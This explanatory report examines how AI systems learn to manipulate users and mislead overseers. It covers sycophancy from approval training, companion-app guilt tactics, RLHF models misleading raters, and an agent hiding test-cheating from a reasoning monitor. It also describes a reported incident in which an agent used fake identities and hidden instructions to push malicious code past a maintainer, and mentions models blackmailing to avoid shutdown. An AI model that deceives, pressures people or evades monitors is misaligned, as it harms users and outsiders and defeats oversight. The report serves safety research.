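The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

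The filter backfired in the booking setting. It stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it left the reward for avoiding bad news in place. The chatbot learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. This behaviour is harder to recognise, because travellers will eventually discover that a ticket does not exist but may never discover that a remark about the weather was an excuse.

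Even the most harmful chatbots often showed little change on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language. When only 2 percent of the therapy patients were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model. This makes sense because a general test is unlikely to contain the signs that trigger the harmful behaviour.

### Training on real users' reactions

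Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested similar training with real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a model to predict which responses would earn a heart ("Love") reaction. They used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train new versions of the chatbot. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted hearts.

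In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28 percent more of them than the version that gave them no weight. Hearts remained rare, rising from about 1.00 to 1.28 per thousand responses. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. A version with a third of the weight received 9.7 percent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4 percent.

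The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. In one conversation, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. This is mostly harmless, but it shows that training can reinforce behavior that accompanies approval without causing it.

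More worryingly, the prediction model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely like being refused. The researchers tried filtering out the conversations that caused this bias, but it made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety score.

The trial did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be more emotionally exposed. But users already gave more hearts in these conversations, so the pattern is not evidence that the chatbot targeted vulnerable people.

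*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on the development of another set of deployed chatbots, reports a similar bias towards the pleasantries that end conversations. The developers concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank possible responses. That should weaken the pressure to please users, but a ranking can still favour a flattering response over a better one.

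### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of a developer making a chatbot too eager to please. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one of them jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

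OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

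*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports a simpler explanation from OpenAI staff, who traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though the company's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

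The user trial, like the training, rewarded responses that people liked, so a chatbot that had learned to flatter people would do well in the trial too. The military pretests in Kandahar mainly checked for clarity and offence, so they would probably have missed the flattery as well.

OpenAI's expert testers were a more independent check, and some of them thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never entered the formal review. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong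 call".

On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early. The commitment to block a release on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good, most directly addresses the main mistake.

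The restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI had better tests by then, but it still had a commercial reason to please users.

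The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. The withdrawn update cannot explain most of these cases, since it was available for only a few days.

There is no evidence that the update singled out vulnerable people. It flattered users in general, which is why so many of them noticed and complained within a weekend. If it had flattered only 2 percent of them, the rest would have had nothing to report.

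### Sycophancy in other chatbots

The GPT-4o update was unusually sycophantic, but milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 11 models and human advisers approved of what people had done or planned to do. The models did so "49% more often" on average. This appears to be a percentage-point gap averaged over three sets of cases, because the human rate in one set was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. That set contained 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

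The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those who got the supportive chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. These effects held across ages, personalities and attitudes to AI.

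Vulnerability may not be limited to a small minority of users. Gullible patients who reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs may be unusual, but most people seem to reward one for taking their side in an argument. Training on approval can produce this sycophancy even if the chatbot doesn't distinguish between users.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from participants' dislike of criticism. The researchers found that people often took neutral responses as approval, which made a neutral version hard to create. The main results are ratings and intentions, and people do not always do what they intend.

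In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harm, using automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming that the user was the victim of a conspiracy. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Even low rates can affect many people when a chatbot is popular. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users, which would be about 560,000 people.

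The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it. Users can give a low rating when they recognise harm, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to do so.

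These ratings show that the incentive in the calculation exists outside simulations, but they do not show that it affected a model through training. The people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues had a preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. Selecting replies this way did not much change how often they were harmful. A developer can therefore avoid much of the bias in raw ratings, but a standard preference model may not reduce harmful replies.

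### Emotional pressure at the end of a conversation

Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, give a clearer example of pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 farewells, the companion responded with one of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at a secret it had yet to share.

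In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

A company that trained a chatbot on the number of messages people send could reward it for annoying them, if annoyed people send more messages. Meta's chatbot was rewarded for hearts and learned to end conversations because people tended to send hearts at the end. A chatbot rewarded for longer conversations might learn to prevent people from leaving. Developers choose which reaction to reward, so they partly control which kind of manipulation is rewarded.

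The audit of companion apps does not show where the tactics came from. Training might have produced them, but a company could also have written them into a character's instructions. A defender would need to see those instructions and the training data to tell which happened.

### How much does approval training explain?

Recent studies disagree about whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training. Much of their sycophancy was already present after they learned from large collections of text and examples of good responses. Later preference training often had little or no effect on it. The four most sycophantic datasets were all collections of example responses.

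However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which training meant to align them with human preferences increased sycophancy. It also cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training can magnify such a bias, but acknowledges that most earlier evidence was observational and did not separate the possible causes.

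Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One test mainly measures agreement about facts, while the other also covers support for the user's behaviour.

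Meta's trial is better evidence about cause, because its versions differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. It shows that rewarding users' reactions can change a chatbot's behaviour, but it doesn't show that such rewards explain most sycophancy elsewhere. A developer who stopped using thumbs-up data would probably still have a somewhat sycophantic chatbot. The null results on general tests also don't rule out a chatbot targeting particular users, since the simulated therapy chatbot passed such tests too.

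### Manipulation without a planner

U.S. Army analysts choose an audience and the act they want from it before they look for vulnerabilities. Training a chatbot on user approval partly reverses this order. The desired act is still set in advance, since it is a thumbs-up for every user, but nobody chooses an audience. Users become targets because they are vulnerable to manipulation that raises their approval.

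An Army team with limited staff would probably ignore an audience that could contribute only 0.008 to its objective. Training takes no separate effort for each audience, so a chatbot can learn to identify and exploit groups that no planner would consider worth targeting. A threat model that includes only large or important audiences would miss these groups.

Manipulation, as defined here, does not require intent, though some people would disagree. The definition depends on how the influence works on a person's reasoning. The therapy chatbot exploited a patient's dependence on it to encourage something harmful, and this damages the patient's reasoning equally whether or not anyone intended it.

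But dropping the requirement of intent could make the term too broad. A badly informed chatbot that gives everyone the same harmful advice is making a mistake, and calling this manipulation would be odd. The therapy chatbot, by contrast, gave sound advice to most patients and harmful advice to those who would reward it. Its behaviour depended on how people were likely to respond, which is part of what people usually mean by purpose.

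Ordinary sycophancy is harder to classify as manipulation, since people often ask for it. In the Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, most users sought confirmation, and the chatbot rarely invented facts outright. Agreeing with someone who asks for agreement may just be bad advice. It becomes more manipulative when the person mistakes the agreement for an independent judgement. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did this when they described sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair.

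Williams and colleagues looked for something closer to intent by having the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it responded. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the patient, and was often willing to deceive patients for their supposed benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. This could be evidence of a strategy, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produces its response. The chatbot had also learned the behaviour without writing any reasoning during training, so the justifications may be rationalisations of what it had already learned to do.

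A defender does not have to settle whether manipulation was intended. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques can apply without intent, and developers are responsible for the rewards they choose even if they never wanted anyone manipulated. Developers also have the conversations and their ratings, so they can read the best-rated conversations with vulnerable people. They can also test whether changing one detail about a user changes the advice, as the researchers did with the two patients.

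## AI systems that mislead or pressure their overseers

An AI agent often depends on one person, such as the reviewer who must approve its code or the rater who marks its answer right or wrong, whereas a chatbot trained on user approval learns from many users, none of whom can stop it alone. Military deception is a closer comparison for the agent's case than a leaflet campaign, because deception planners target a particular decision-maker. US doctrine treats deception as a separate activity with its own joint manual, though psychological operations can support it.

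### Deceiving one decision-maker

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *JP 3-13.4* separates a deception's goal from its objective. The goal is what the deception will contribute to the commander's mission, and the objective is what the adversary must do, or not do, to achieve it. The deception target is the enemy decision-maker with the authority to make that choice, and conduits are the channels that carry information to the target. The edition that replaced the 2012 version makes clear that the target need not be in the military.

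The Allied deception before the 1944 Normandy landings fits this scheme. The goal was to get ashore and stay there, and the objective was for German troops near Calais to remain where they were. The targets were Hitler and the few commanders who could move those troops. The conduits were double agents, fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft.

Planners of a military deception start with what they want the target to do, then work out what the target would have to think to do it, and what the target would have to see to think that. The Allies wanted the Germans to keep troops at Calais, so the Germans had to think the main attack would come there. To think that, they had to see signs of an army gathering in south-east England.

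US doctrine also recommends reinforcing what the target already believes, because changing a belief is harder. The Germans already considered Calais the most likely landing place, since it was the shortest crossing. A deception can therefore succeed without changing the target's beliefs. Psychological operations also start close to an audience's existing beliefs, but they usually try to change them.

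An overseer resembles a deception target. One person or a small group has the authority to approve the AI system's work, and the channels that reach them are known in advance: the work itself, the test results and the system's summary of what it did. The system may produce all three. An enemy commander can use scouts to gather information independently, but a busy reviewer may know almost nothing about the work except what the system supplied.

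The comparison is weaker in other respects. Commanders expect their enemies to deceive them, but an overseer usually assumes that the system is trying to help, and a deceiver can conveniently reinforce that belief. Deception in military doctrine is also planned, whereas an AI system can mislead its overseers without any plan.

### Raters who approved wrong answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from human raters. If the raters can't always tell correct answers from incorrect ones, training can reward answers for looking correct.

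In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. After training, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

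The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were hard to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to run. Evaluators saw a confident, consistent explanation, thought the answer was correct and approved it, which is the kind of sequence a deception planner tries to produce. But a planner works backwards from the desired action, whereas the models learned what evaluators needed to see through trial and error in training.

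Wen and colleagues also tried a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward didn't depend on how well a model explained its answer, so evaluators often marked answers as "unsure". A developer who compared the models by human approval might therefore have released the misleading one. The perfect reward also needs an answer key, which developers don't have for the work where they most need human judgement.

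The evaluators had only a few minutes and the models were small by current standards, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well a careful expert would review a modern system. A reviewer with a whole afternoon would catch more, but agents now produce work that would take a person many hours to check, so the reviewer may be as short of time as the evaluators were.

Later research found a similar problem with automated overseers. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor the written reasoning of a coding agent that sometimes cheated on its tests. At first the agent often wrote openly about cheating, which made it easy to catch. When the researchers penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent learned to satisfy the monitor by cheating without mentioning it.

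By 2026, researchers were also comparing what a model wrote in its reasoning with what it reported to others. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models would undermine AI safety research. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6 and was significantly more likely to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave this way. An overseer who read only Mythos Preview's final outputs would have been easier to mislead than one who also read its reasoning.

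### The pressure on a software maintainer

The best-documented case of an AI agent pressuring a gatekeeper happened in July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve protected data from a small simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, they had mistakenly told it that the intended route was off limits.

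After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), it searched GitHub for a project it believed the machine downloaded software from. It then submitted a malicious change to that project, which belonged to real developers with no connection to the test.

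Someone on the project had to approve the change. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious, but the agent replied that the warning was unfair. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add malicious code again. Another of the agent's fake identities vouched for the change by email and on the public discussion page.

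The maintainer refused. The agent was still trying when it used up the computing budget for the run.

In the deception manual's terms, the objective was an approval, the target was the maintainer with authority to grant it, and the conduits were the proposed change, the emails and the public discussion. The maintainer had to believe that the code was harmless and that other people wanted it, so the agent made both appear true. Mythos 5 invented people to influence the maintainer, whereas Army analysts look for real people who already influence their target.

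The agent could also rely on an existing belief that strangers make useful contributions. This belief is common among open-source maintainers, and this project invited outside contributions. The outside developer's warning removed that advantage. The agent then had to persuade people who had good reason to distrust it, which should be harder according to the doctrine. One failed attempt is only weak evidence for this, because the maintainer might have rejected the code anyway.

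The agent mostly used deception, including false identities and hiding the purpose of the code. The repeated requests and the appearance of support from other people added social pressure, which is closer to manipulation. The agent made no recorded threat to punish the maintainer for refusing, so there was no coercion.

The agent also left hidden instructions where it expected the developers' AI coding tools to read and follow them. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic found similar attempts to steer an AI code reviewer in five of eight other runs. A maintainer who delegates checking to an AI tool therefore gives an attacker another reviewer to deceive, one that may follow instructions hidden in the code it reviews.

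The maintainer was an overseer only in a limited sense. They could reject the agent's change but could not retrain the agent or shut it down, and the agent claimed to be human. The staff at UK AISI had far more control, and neither they nor Anthropic reported that the agent tried to deceive them.

### How unusual was the incident?

UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. But most of the 19 actions came from the single campaign against the GitHub project, so the one-in-five figure is not the rate at which Mythos 5 pressured people. Anthropic said it had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any earlier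 incident or internal evaluation.

The faulty instructions made the task very hard, if not impossible, to solve within the rules, which probably encouraged the agent to try other methods. They can't be the full explanation, because UK AISI found that in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the information it needed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but nobody had specifically forbidden social engineering either, because the testers had not thought they needed to.

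A case outside the laboratory suggests that maintainers may face other kinds of pressure. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a change submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name as a gatekeeper. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) mention this case alongside their own experiments in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

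The matplotlib post came after the decision, so it may have worked more as retaliation than as persuasion. It could still affect later decisions if other maintainers accept changes to avoid similar treatment. The case is weaker evidence about the agent's own tendencies than the UK AISI incident, because an anonymous person ran the agent and outsiders could not check all of that person's instructions.

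Lynch and colleagues also recall experiments from the previous year in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were invented, but they belong in the same threat model. An agent trying to get a particular decision from an overseer could deceive, manipulate or coerce that person, and a reviewer trained only to spot false statements would be unprepared for manipulation or coercion.

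### Replaying the attack

Researchers can take the record of an AI agent's run, stop at a chosen point, edit what the model has been told, and let it continue with simulated responses in place of the real internet. This is close to rerunning a military deception with one message changed, which historians can't do with the records and survivor interviews available to them.

Anthropic replayed the GitHub run many times. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points. When the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13 percent. In replays from later points, it stopped by itself only 2 percent of the time, and only 5 percent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that the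 attack had gained "momentum".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate analysis for UK AISI, which started at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious change. Long runs produce more text than the model can handle at once, so the system periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples.

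They then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. The order worked much better than the facts that justified it, but not reliably. The researchers note that developers would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where the model might give it more weight.

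A reminder of real harm cut attacks sharply in Anthropic's early replays but made no difference in UK AISI's. Timing is a likely reason. UK AISI introduced the reminder after the model had already prepared the change, and Anthropic's late edits also had little effect. The type of edit differed too. Anthropic's early edit put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while UK AISI supplied evidence and left the model to draw the conclusion. A warning from an overseer may do more good before the agent has settled on a plan than a much stronger warning afterwards.

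### Saying one thing and doing another

Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped Mythos 5 and asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, it more often than not answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked when the researchers let the task continue. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would cause harm.

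The gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even so, developers have the same reason as the Army to prefer behaviour to survey answers as evidence. A model that answers questions about ethics well in an interview may act differently during a hard task.

During the task, Mythos 5 often called the maintainer a simulated character, for poor reasons. The most common reason, given in 90 percent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files in their projects. It sometimes argued that the test had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. In 12 percent of answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment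 was artificial, although the date was correct.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task. If the model simply lacked ability, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion, and Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did. But the researchers had no access to information about its training, so they could not establish why it reasoned this way.

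Like the German commanders before Normandy, Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence to fit what it already expected, but no enemy was feeding it false signs. Part of the error came from the model's own summaries, which described real people as "personas" and carried the mistake into later stages of the run. The summaries can't fully explain the attacks, because the attacks continued in replays where the researchers had replaced this wording.

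This sort of reasoning can mislead overseers even if the model isn't trying to. Suppose a monitor checks an agent's reasoning for an intention to harm people. If the agent has written that its target is simulated, the monitor may conclude that the attack is a legitimate part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason. A monitor needs to check the agent's claims against the evidence.

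Some attacks had no such excuse. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a monitor that looks only for such reasoning would miss the rest.

### Newer models and recognised tests

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, UK AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent could attack outsiders who had nothing to do with the task. It ran each challenge several times and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

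| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
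| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so a more capable version with the same inclinations might have tried. The low figure for Opus 4.8 may be an underestimate, because most of its runs reached the text length limit and ended early. It still created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs and influenced a human reviewer in 6 percent.

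Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better here and in Anthropic's own replays, where they began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. UK AISI was less sure, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it said alignment 45 percent of the time.

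Evaluators who simulate a task are also practicing deception. The model is the target, and the simulated websites and tool results are the conduits, which must be realistic enough that the model acts as it would in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so UK AISI left it out of the main analysis of the replays. A deception planner would expect deceiving models to get harder, because a model that already suspects a test can take any small flaw as confirmation.

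A model that recognises a test may attack more readily than in ordinary use because it thinks nobody real is involved, or it may behave better because it thinks somebody is checking its conduct. So GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may overstate the danger, and Opus 5.5's zero may understate it. But neither belief makes attacking an outsider part of the task, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real person whom it described as simulated. UK AISI therefore recommends taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

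Developers can partly measure the problem by looking inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such measurements for the later Mythos 5.2. An automated judge found that awareness of a test had shaped some choice the model made in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. If researchers could suppress the awareness and repeat UK AISI's challenges, they could begin to separate the effect of better training from the effect of being observed.

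### What overseers can inspect

People who run AI agents usually have a complete record of what the agent did, and often its written reasoning, whereas a commander who suspects a deception can't freely read the enemy's planning documents. UK AISI stopped all its runs of the hacking challenge within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, and reviewed each one over the next few days. But the record helped only after the fact, because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July and was caught by general security monitoring. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public Fable 5 model would have flagged the attack immediately.

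Records can also become too numerous for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which was discovered only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

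The search was impressive, but it relied on one Claude model to judge the records of others. If the reviewing model also tends to accept weak evidence that a target is simulated, it could judge the same behaviour acceptable. Both UK AISI and Anthropic have arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine their incidents, which gives some protection against errors that Anthropic's models share.

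Overseers can also retrain the system, an option with no military equivalent. An army that discovers a deception can stop believing the enemy's false signals but can't make the enemy less inclined to send them. But retraining depends on the overseers' judgement. Raters who accept a persuasive wrong answer will reward it, and a developer who penalises every visible sign of misconduct may teach the system to misbehave without showing those signs. Keeping some tests and monitors out of training would at least give the developer evidence from checks the model hadn't learned to pass.

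The maintainer on GitHub could not read the agent's reasoning, replay the conversation or change the model, and had to judge a stranger's code from the code itself and a few messages. UK AISI credited ordinary caution with stopping the attack, including an outside developer's decision to run the suspicious code in isolation before anyone approved it. That check worked because it did not depend on what the agent said about itself.
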